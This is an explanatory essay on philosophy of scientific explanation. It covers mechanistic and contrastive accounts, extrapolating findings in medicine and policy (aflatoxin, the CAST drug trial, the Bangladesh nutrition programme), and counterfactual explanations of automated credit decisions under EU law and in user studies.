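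| **Capacity** | Why is your laptop slower than your friend's at heavy computation? Because it has less memory. | How is a laptop able to do heavy computation at all? An account of its processor, memory and storage would also say what replacing each of them would do. |

The language model that refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia also provides an example of each kind. We can ask why it refused rather than complied, or trace everything inside the network that led to the refusal. We can ask why one version of a model refuses such requests when an earlier version granted them, or how the model is able to recognise harmful requests in general.

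People who compare contrastive explanation with mechanistic explanation are usually comparing the top left and bottom right cells of the table, which differ in two ways at once. If an account of a mechanism gives better predictions than an explanation of a single refusal, the reason may be that it explains a capacity, or simply that it covers more contrasts.

### Does a mechanism explain a capacity or a process?

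Craver usually says that a mechanism explains the "behaviour" of a system. Ylikoski objects that this word can mean either an event or a capacity, and that the two need different explanations. A muscle's behaviour might be one contraction or its ability to contract.

Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, agree that "behaviour" is too vague, but they reject Ylikoski's alternative. They argue that mechanisms explain processes, such as a muscle contracting, and not capacities. By Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, a mechanism consists partly of activities, so it exists only while something is happening, but a glass is fragile even when nothing is happening to it. We explain its fragility by saying that the bonds between its molecules are easily broken, which is another capacity. Kaiser and Krickel also claim that biologists who study muscles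 want to explain the steps by which a muscle contracts, rather than its ability to contract.

Their argument depends on that definition, and they concede that mechanisms could explain capacities if mechanisms could consist of objects with capacities of their own. The dispute also matters less in practice than it seems to, because biologists who describe the steps of a muscle contraction expect the same steps to occur whenever a nerve signal arrives under normal conditions. That expectation makes their description an account of what muscles are able to do rather than a detailed history of one event.

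### Which details matter?

Any real system has far more parts than an explanation can include. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers of mechanism have not said how to choose among them. Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitters, which are chemical signals, when it receives them from elsewhere. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane, which open and let in sodium. The resulting change in voltage across the membrane opens more channels and spreads along the cell. At the far end, calcium enters and the cell releases its own neurotransmitters.

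Franklin-Hall then describes three bad explanations of the same capacity:

- One replaces a step with a slight vibration of the membrane, which we are to suppose always accompanies the binding but has no effect on the release.
- Another divides the neuron into four chunks and says that each chunk changes the state of the next.
- The last describes every atom.

All three describe organised parts and connect the input to the output, and nothing in them is false.

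A good theory of causation can rule out the vibration, because stopping it would not change the release. The chunks are harder to rule out. They pass Craver's test, since changing a quarter of the neuron can change what the neuron releases, and stimulating the neuron changes what each quarter does. Franklin-Hall objects that defining the right parts as the ones scientists use only reports what scientists do, without explaining why they are right to do it. If breaking a system into parts improves an explanation, it is also unclear why we should stop before reaching atoms. Franklin-Hall concludes that defenders of mechanistic explanation have left their account half finished, not that mechanistic explanation is mistaken.

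Siegel and Craver say that a constitutive explanation needs some but not all details of the mechanism, and that adding more does not always improve the explanation. They leave open where to stop adding detail, so they have not answered the objection.

Contrasts help us choose the right parts, which are the ones that would differ between the cases we want to compare. The account in terms of chunks correctly predicts what the neuron will do when it receives its usual input, but not the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels. To explain why a drugged neuron fails when a normal one works, we have to mention the channels.

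This works less well when we want to predict behaviour after changes nobody has thought of yet, because we don't know which comparisons we will need. Listing all the smallest parts doesn't solve this problem. Anyone who has the weights of a neural network has a complete and accurate list of its smallest parts, but they may have no idea how it recognises a harmful request.

### Backups

Cummins observed in 1975 that the function of his left kidney was to remove waste from his blood, even though he could have managed without it. If a surgeon removes either kidney, the other still removes the waste, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Ylikoski calls this systemic redundancy, and he notes that engineers build it into nuclear power stations.

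Redundancy makes it risky to predict from experiments that remove one part at a time. Someone who knew only that some patients survive losing the left kidney and others survive losing the right might expect a patient to survive losing both, but someone who knew what kidneys do would not. Researchers could remove parts in pairs, but a system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and some capacities may have more than one backup.

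The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part helps to produce a capacity because the system loses the capacity without it. Ylikoski describes systems in which one part would block a capacity if another part did not stop it. For example, many lawnmowers have a cut-out that stops the engine unless someone holds down a bar. If the bar breaks off, the mower can't run, but the bar doesn't help to turn the blade.

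### Same capacity, different mechanism

Cummins compares two calculating machines. One multiplies by the school method. The other uses repeated addition, so it works out 27 times 32 by adding up thirty-two 27s. Both have the capacity to multiply and they give the same answers, but they take different amounts of time. The repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The other machine's time depends roughly on the number of digits in the multiplier, so it takes about as long to multiply by 24 as by 12.

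We can therefore tell the machines apart by a side effect that nobody designed. This evidence is not conclusive, because Cummins imagines a third machine that multiplies by some other method and delays its answers to imitate a repeated adder. We might detect the imitation by giving it very large numbers, if it took too long to calculate the right delay.

Ylikoski argues that the more capacities two systems share, the less their mechanisms can differ. Many mechanisms could produce the right products, but fewer could also match another system's timing and mistakes. So a long and varied record of what a system does is some evidence of how it works, even if nobody has looked inside.

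### The right surroundings

A system has its capacities only in certain surroundings, which explanations usually take for granted. Ylikoski's example is an electric drill left inside a nuclear reactor. The drill now has the capacity to cause a major disaster, but taking it apart would not show why. Even a perfect account of its motor would not help us predict the disaster unless we also knew that the drill was in the reactor.

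A system's surroundings can also depend on the system itself. In a gene knockout experiment, biologists disable one gene in an embryonic mouse cell and compare the adult mouse with a normal one, keeping both in the same conditions. Ylikoski points out that in the wild, a mouse without the gene might seek out different conditions, which would affect how it develops. The experiment would miss this part of the gene's influence.

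### From the mechanism to the event, and back again

Franklin-Hall notes that a description of a mechanism explains a capacity directly, and can also explain a particular event if we add the starting conditions. The school method explains how someone is able to multiply. If we add that they started with 27 and 32, it also explains why they wrote 864. If they wrote 894 instead, we can explain that by also adding that they believed three sevens were 24.

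We often don't know a system's starting conditions, so we may understand it without being able to predict what it will do. Cummins says that we can explain the path of a falling leaf but have no hope of predicting it. He also says that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and that the explanation did not improve the predictions at all. But a table describes the tides in a harbour as it was when people measured them. If engineers then build a large barrier across its mouth, someone who understands what moves the water has a better chance of predicting the new tides.

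It is much harder to get from an event to the mechanism. If a machine answers 864 rather than 837, the explanation is that we asked it to multiply 27 by 32 rather than by 31. That explanation holds for any machine that multiplies correctly, whether it uses the school method, adds repeatedly or looks up every answer in a table. Gene knockouts have a similar limit. They show what difference a gene makes but not how, although Ylikoski says they often provide important clues.

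We learn more if we can watch the inside of the machine while it works. If we see it add up thirty-two 27s, we know how it produced that answer, but not whether it does the same with other numbers or also has another method. We need more cases to find out how much of the capacity this mechanism accounts for.

If we can't look inside a system, its mistakes are often more informative than its correct answers, because different mechanisms tend to go wrong in different ways. Suppose a machine gives 135 for 27 times 32. It may be using the school method without the shift, adding 54 (27 times 2) to 81 (27 times 3). But a repeated adder that stopped after five additions would also give 135. To tell them apart, we could ask for 27 times 43. A machine that skips the shift will give 189, and one that always stops after five additions will give 135 again.

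## Carrying findings to new cases in medicine and social science

Doctors and governments constantly apply findings from one group of people to another, which philosophers call extrapolation. Many philosophers have argued that extrapolation is safer when we know the mechanism, and we can check this claim against a long record of attempts to extrapolate in medicine and social policy.

### Why a mechanism should help

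The philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal generalisation only has to hold over some range of changes to be useful. If you double the weight on a spring, it stretches twice as far, until the weight is heavy enough to deform it. Within that range, we can predict how far an extra weight will stretch the spring. The result of a medical trial is a similar generalisation. It holds for patients like those in the trial, but the trial does not show how much further it extends.

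Woodward's definition of a mechanism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, breaks a generalisation like this into smaller ones. Each part follows its own rule, and changing one part leaves the rules for the others as they were. Suppose someone replaces the spring in a kitchen scale with one twice as stiff. A record of the scale's old readings is now misleading, but a person who knows how the spring moves the pointer can work out that every reading will be half what it was.

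Nancy Cartwright attributes regular behaviour to a "nomological machine", a set of parts whose arrangement, capacities and environment are stable enough to produce it. *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, by Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, uses the example of Kepler's law that planets travel in ellipses. The law follows from Newton's laws if we add a description of the arrangement: a large mass and a small one, some distance apart, moving relative to each other and too far from anything else for its pull to matter.

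We can use Newton's laws, but not Kepler's law, to predict what happens when a third body comes near, because each pair of bodies still attracts in the same way and we can add up the pulls. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position.

### The extrapolator's circle

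The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that the new case is like the old one unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Daniel Steel, whose book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about extrapolation in biology and social science, calls this simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know about two groups, because we know of fewer differences between them. Trott reviewed the book because research on large language models seems to face many of the same problems.

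We could instead check that the same mechanism operates in both groups, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple version. Suppose experiments on one population show that X causes Y through Z. To check that another population has the same mechanism, we would have to learn that X causes Z and that Z causes Y there. But then we would already know that X causes Y there, and we would not have needed the experiments on the first population.

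Steel proposes comparing only some of the stages, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the group they can study. They then compare the two groups at the stages where a difference is most likely. The most useful stage to compare is a bottleneck, Steel's term for a late stage that every effect of the cause must pass through. If the cause changes what happens at the bottleneck in both groups, no earlier difference between them has blocked its effect, so researchers don't have to study the earlier stages. They still need the original experiments for the last link, from the bottleneck to the outcome.

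### Rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that it causes cancer in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxin to find out whether they respond to it more like rats or mice.

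Researchers compared the stages instead. In the first, mice, rats and humans all convert aflatoxin into another compound, and mice do so fastest. In the second, the body makes that compound harmless. Mice do this extremely well, but rats and humans do not. In rats, the remaining compound binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory and in cancer-promoting genes in rats that had eaten aflatoxin, but not in rats that hadn't. Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse.

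Knowing half of this mechanism would have been worse than knowing none of it, because someone who had compared only the first stage would have expected mice to be in the most danger, when they were in the least.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel has not escaped the circle. They say researchers had to study humans to show that humans and rats are alike at each stage, which made the rat studies redundant. They also object that some of the human evidence came only from laboratory blood samples, not from patients' outcomes. But these complaints conflict. If the human evidence did not extend to cancer, it could not have made the rat studies redundant, because only those studies showed that the early stages end in tumours.

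Khosrowi worries instead that the aflatoxin case was not really a prediction. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer, and the question was whether aflatoxin was responsible, either instead of hepatitis B or along with it. This is a question about the causes of effects, like Ann's question about her aspirin. Population data also helped to answer it, since people who had eaten aflatoxin had more liver cancer even after researchers took hepatitis B into account. Governments usually want to know what will happen if they do something for the first time, when no such data exist.

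### Predicting what nobody has tried

Khosrowi's example is a plan to give people free bed nets treated with insecticide. The nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in a region has ever received a net, no survey can show how many people there would hang them up. We could find out by handing some out, but then we would be repeating the original experiment instead of extrapolating from it.

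Researchers can still check some of the links by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a net. Khosrowi admits that people may overestimate how carefully they would follow instructions, or say whatever will get them a free net.

Economists often try to allow for differences between places by measuring them and adjusting the forecast. Suppose that a year of schooling raises test scores by 4 points, plus 2 points for each weekly hour of supplementary teaching:

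effect of schooling = 4 + 2 × hours

Where students get three hours of extra teaching, the effect is 10 points, and we would predict 6 for a place where they get one hour. But Khosrowi imagines a place where students look down on classmates who need extra teaching, so the teaching damages those classmates' confidence and lowers their marks. If each hour there takes away 2 points instead of adding them, the true effect is 2 points, a third of what we predicted. Measuring the hours more accurately would not correct the prediction, because the rule relating hours to marks is different there. In Woodward's terms, this place is outside the range over which our rule holds.

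A policy can also change the system it acts on. Steel describes a Malaysian village, studied by the anthropologist James Scott, where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, so landowners began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers, and wages fell. The landowners also had less reason to give the feasts and bonuses that had kept labourers loyal to them. An accurate description of the village before the project would have gone out of date, but someone who understood why the landowners gave feasts might have guessed that they would have less reason to continue.

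### A plausible mechanism that predicted the wrong result

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987.

According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial's design, doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and enrolled only those who responded. The link from the drug to the extra beats therefore held for everyone in the trial. The organisers nevertheless stopped giving both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months:

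| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Of the patients taking a drug, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide.

The trial investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people, but we can still use their figures to judge whether a drug made the difference for a particular patient who died while taking one. The death rate was about 2.4 times as high with the drugs as without them. By the formula used for Ann's aspirin, the probability that such a patient would have survived those ten months without the drug was at least 58 per cent, ignoring sampling error.

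The doctors wrongly treated the extra beats as a bottleneck, as if the drugs could affect survival only through them. The drugs must have affected survival by some other route, and checking every link in one causal chain cannot rule out a second. The extra beats may also have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not help the patient.

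The researchers tried again with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the enrolment rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it. The longer part of the trial found no benefit either.

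### From Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh

The Indian state of Tamil Nadu ran a nutrition programme for young children and for pregnant and nursing women. Its staff weighed the children every month, provided extra food and taught mothers about nutrition. Howick and colleagues cite independent surveys in which severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months and by half among those aged 6 to 60 months.

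Bangladesh then adopted the same model. White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, reports that World Bank evaluators found no significant effect on children's nutrition overall, although the most malnourished children did benefit. The evaluators went through the steps by which the programme should have worked:

| What had to happen | What happened in Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed. | About 90 per cent of eligible women did. |
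| Staff admit the children who need help. | Most staff could not tell from sample growth charts which children to admit. |
| Mothers decide what their children eat. | Men did the shopping, and in some homes the mother-in-law was in charge. |
| The food adds to what people already eat. | Some of it went to other people or replaced a meal. |
| Mothers follow the advice. | They learned it, but many did not put it into practice. |
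| The advice makes a difference. | Some of it was about gaining weight in pregnancy, which does little to prevent low birth weight. |

Cartwright used the two programmes as an example in a presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association. On her account, a cause produces its effect only under supporting conditions, which may be missing in a new place. Teaching mothers about food improves children's diets only if mothers control the food. The surveys in Tamil Nadu compared districts with and without the programme. If mothers controlled the food in both groups, the comparison could not have shown that their control mattered. The comparison between years in Lipton's famine example had the same limitation.

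White's team checked parts of this explanation of the failure. They tested the staff with the growth charts, and they found that in the more conservative areas women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part. But White does not say how much each broken link contributed, and with so many links it would be easy to explain almost any failure afterwards.

The original programme's effectiveness is also uncertain. White says that nobody had evaluated it rigorously by the standards of 2009. The Bangladeshi programme's own figures had looked like a success too, until evaluators realised that malnutrition was falling across the whole country because of bigger rice harvests, higher incomes and cheaper rice.

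The evaluators recommended training the staff better and including husbands and mothers-in-law in the counselling. The World Bank expanded the programme nationwide without these changes, and the programme closed early three years later. Howick and colleagues warn that a fix based on the mechanism could have backfired. In their hypothetical example, consultants tell the staff to give the food directly to mothers, and resentful husbands and mothers-in-law become abusive.

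That danger calls for care in choosing the repair, but it doesn't justify ignoring the diagnosis. The Communication Initiative describes a later programme in Bangladesh that involved husbands and mothers-in-law and did report an impact. But that programme also differed in other ways, such as better delivery, so its success is only weak evidence that the relatives had been the problem.

### Warnings are easier than promises

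Besides the circle, Howick and colleagues raise three objections to extrapolating from mechanisms. The first is that our knowledge of mechanisms is often mistaken or incomplete, as it was in CAST.

They also point out that researchers usually discover mechanisms in tightly controlled laboratory conditions, which may resemble ordinary life no more than a trial does. In the laboratory, for example, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. But in a clinical study it did not lower people's levels of certain steroids, presumably because something else compensated.

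Howick and colleagues also object that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. A defender could reply that another, undiscovered mechanism explains why some patients improve and others get worse. They answer that this assumes the body is deterministic. Who is right makes little difference for prediction, because doctors can't use a mechanism they don't know about.

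They accept that mechanisms sometimes help. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery, but it may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one. A brain scan shows which kind of stroke a patient has had, so doctors can tell which trial results apply. Another example is benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors had reason to expect that it might harm them.

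This last example suggests that a mechanism is more useful for warning that a result will not carry over than for assuring us that it will. One broken link justifies a warning, but we can promise a benefit only if every link holds and no side route causes harm. If a benefit depends on five links, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding in a new place, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent.

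### Explaining only after the event

Jon Elster, a social theorist, is more pessimistic about social science. In *A plea for mechanisms* (1998), he says that mechanisms "allow us to explain but not to predict". One of his examples is children of alcoholics, some of whom become alcoholics themselves while others never drink. Doing what your parents do is one mechanism, and doing the opposite is another. We can't tell in advance which will apply to a particular child, but once the child has grown up we may think we know why they turned out as they did.

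Elster uses "mechanism" for a common causal pattern that either starts under conditions we don't know or has results we can't determine. This is a looser sense than an organised set of parts. Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*, illustrates the second sort with swimming lessons. The lessons make people better swimmers, which lowers the risk of drowning, but also more confident, which can raise it. We know both effects but not which is larger.

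Explanations of this kind are weaker than they seem. If one sister drinks and the other does not, their father's drinking can't explain why the first became an alcoholic rather than a teetotaller, because both grew up with it. His drinking fails Lipton's difference condition, as syphilis did when both Smith and Jones had it. An explanation that fits either outcome can't help us predict which one will occur.

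Persson replies that further research can often settle the matter in a particular case. If we knew the water temperature, the drinking habits and how a particular group had trained, we might be able to say whether lessons made that group safer. Elster thought that once we find the missing conditions, we have replaced the mechanism with a law. Persson disagrees, because what we learn may hold only in that setting. A model that explained inflation by the growth of the money supply and a few other factors worked well for Sri Lanka but failed badly for South Korea. So social scientists can make predictions, but only over a narrow range, and they often don't know where that range ends.

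### How writers choose their cases

One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens or always happens. CAST refutes the idea that a plausible mechanism is always safe to act on once researchers have confirmed its main step. The aflatoxin research shows that researchers can identify which animal is a reliable model for humans by comparing a few stages of the mechanism.

Cases like these can't show how often mechanisms lead to correct predictions, because writers choose the ones that suit their argument. Howick and colleagues, who are sceptical, use CAST. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues that extrapolation from animals is more reliable the more directly researchers compare the mechanisms, and its example is the development of statins, which were a great success. Even the same drug can provide examples for both sides. St John's wort did not lower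 the steroids in the study that Howick and colleagues cite, but it does lower the level of ciclosporin, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, much as the laboratory work would suggest. Nobody has counted the predictions, so we can't tell whether twenty failures, for example, came from forty predictions, which would be alarming, or from two thousand, which would not.

We can't easily correct for this, because both successes and failures go unrecorded. Nobody writes a paper when a drug works in the next town just as its mechanism suggests, and a failure can go unnoticed if nobody runs a trial. Before CAST, for example, doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and they could see the extra beats disappear.

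Hindsight also distorts the record by making benoxaprofen's breakdown in the liver look like an obvious reason for suspicion. The liver breaks down a great many drugs, and most of them do not kill elderly patients. To judge whether the mechanism was a useful warning sign, we would need to know how many safe drugs doctors would also have suspected because of it.

These cases also don't compare mechanistic explanations with contrastive ones. CAST corrected the doctors' prediction with results from the kind of patient they wanted to treat, so no extrapolation was needed. Planners did extrapolate from a comparison of districts in Tamil Nadu, and they also went wrong. In a fair test, some people would get a contrastive explanation and others a mechanistic one, and all of them would write down predictions about the same new cases, chosen before anyone knew the results. This would be slow and expensive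 in medicine, but researchers can run a neural network on thousands of new inputs in an afternoon.

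## Counterfactual explanations given to people affected by automated decisions

Banks, employers and public bodies use trained models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. A popular proposal is to give people who receive an unfavourable decision a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to their details that would have led to a different decision. This is a contrastive explanation whose foil is the decision they wanted. Computer scientists have published several hundred algorithms for generating such explanations (Byrne, 2026, *Imaginative Thought*). But in a review of almost 120 papers on the subject, fewer than 20 per cent had tested how people understood the explanations (cited in Celar and Byrne, 2023, *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*).

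### What people ask

People often want to know about more than a single decision. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retired people live. Each person considered one system, either an algorithm that makes predictions about employment or a health wristband for elderly people in care, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. A researcher answered any questions they had. People who thought the system risky asked what its owners intended it for, while people who thought it fairly safe asked how it worked. A counterfactual explanation of one decision would answer neither question. But these people were judging a proposed system that had not yet refused them anything.

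People who do ask about a single decision usually do not state the foil. In 1990, the psychologist Denis Hilton published work linking the foil to what the questioner had expected. He and others also sorted foils into kinds, much as Hesslow did, but a listener cannot tell from a list of kinds which foil a particular questioner has in mind.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners work out which alternative someone has in mind when they ask why something happened. They wrote 15 short stories, three variations on each of five scenes, and recruited 200 Americans, about 50 for each of four tasks. In one scene, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The first group chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as why she opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Before learning what Sally did, the second group said what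 could happen next. The third group said which alternative was closest to what she did, and the fourth said what could have happened instead.

The fourth group's answers best predicted the foils that the first group chose, with a correlation of 0.82 across all the options, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that learning the outcome changes which alternatives seem relevant. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window. Readers may at first expect Frank to do something, but once they know that Sally opened the window, the obvious foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning.

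Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, none of them still current, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Guessing among three options would match in about 5. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people who ask a chatbot "why" to consider stating the foil.

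A lender that gives counterfactual explanations avoids this problem by assuming that the foil is approval. This assumption is usually right, but an applicant whom the same lender approved last year may want to know what has changed.

### The smallest change that would have worked

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method that most later work builds on. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The method finds such statements by searching for the smallest change to a person's data that gives the desired result.

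The search resembles training in reverse, because it holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data, looking for the altered data x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the penalty for missing y′. Because the formula takes the largest value over all λ, any miss makes the penalty infinite, so the solution is the x′ closest to x that produces y′. In practice, the program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′.

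We also need a way to compare a change in income with a change in, say, years of employment. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that feature, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in feature| ÷ MAD of feature

Suppose a lender gives each applicant points and approves anyone with at least 40:

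points = income in thousands − 1.5 × debts in thousands + 5 × years in current job

An applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in her job for two years. She has 30 − 15 + 10 = 25 points, so the lender refuses her. Suppose also that the MAD is £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debts and three years for time in the job. Each of these changes would have got her the loan:

| Change | Points | Distance |
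|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 45 − 15 + 10 = 40 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| Debts fall to nothing | 30 − 0 + 10 = 40 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Years in job rise to five | 30 − 15 + 25 = 40 | 3/3 = 1.0 |
| Income rises to £36,000 and debts fall to £4,000 | 36 − 6 + 10 = 40 | 6/10 + 6/4 = 2.1 |

A counterfactual explanation could tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job for five years. This is true but useless to someone who needs the money now. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

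The distance measure greatly affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When they used a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the answers included an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. When they divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, the answers left earlier grades unchanged and gave plausible exam scores.

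A small change to the input can also flip the decision without explaining anything to the person looking at it. If the input is a photograph, almost the same search will find pixel changes that are too small to see but make the network label the picture as something else. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must be something that could really occur, but they leave open how to guarantee this for images.

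Even a sensible counterfactual can be bad advice, because it assumes everything else stays the same. If our applicant raises her income to £45,000 by changing jobs, her years in the job go back to zero. She then has 45 − 15 + 0 = 30 points, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation of the first refusal was still correct. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, but reply that an accurate model of how people's circumstances affect one another would be very hard to build and explain. They suggest calculating some changes together, such as income and career.

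### What EU law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a bad risk.

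Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the firm told her.

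The Court of Justice instead held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the firm's system was. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that requirement.

The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release uses equally cautious wording, saying that this "could in particular be appropriate". So the Court allowed counterfactual explanations without requiring them or promising that they would always be enough. It also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. A single counterfactual might include her age but omit her address, even if the firm used both, so a firm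 that sent nothing else would probably be taking a legal risk.

The right covers both how the decision-making works and the result in the individual case, so the Court asked for some explanation of a capacity as well as of an event. Firms often object that the workings are a trade secret. The Court held that a firm making this objection must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance.

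Dun & Bradstreet's answer to the woman shows that explanations can be false. A regulator with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by running the altered data through it. A statement that the firm weighted the data equally is harder to check, because someone has to examine the calculation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only automated decisions. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems are among the last to take effect.

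### Can people predict the next decision?

An explanation can satisfy a court without helping anyone predict what the system will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early test of simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen explanations can predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 students and used two neural networks, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

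In one test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. The second test covers nearby changes, where counterfactual explanations should do best.

One of the five methods that Hase and Bansal tried was close to Wachter's. It showed students the edits that would move an input from one output to the other. Across both kinds of data, it raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points, so the study could not tell whether it helped at all. Only two results were clear:

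- LIME, a method that approximates the model near one input with a short list of weights, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from about 71 per cent.
- A method that shows the most similar stored example raised accuracy on edited inputs by nearly 10 points, from about 63 per cent.

Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, so we would expect about one to look clear by chance. They also had only about four students for each combination of method and data. Still, they found no sign that the explanations students rated highly were the ones that helped them predict, which is a useful warning about ratings.

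Celar and Byrne compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in larger experiments. In the first, 177 people learned about an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's weight, sex, drinks and drinking time, and whether they had eaten. Participants saw 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, then predicted its decisions in 16 new cases. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach.

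Half the participants saw an unfamiliar version instead. Celar and Byrne kept the numbers and the logic but changed the labels, so the app judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. For example, units of alcohol became pH, and body weight became "occupational exposure limit".

Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but predicted equally well with either kind. In a second experiment, other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne then repeated both experiments with an app that always gave the wrong answer and a matching wrong explanation. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the app's, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

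| | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct app, predicting its decision | 66% | 56% |
| Correct app, making one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Wrong app, predicting its decision | 42% | 52% |
| Wrong app, making one's own decision | 43% | 53% |

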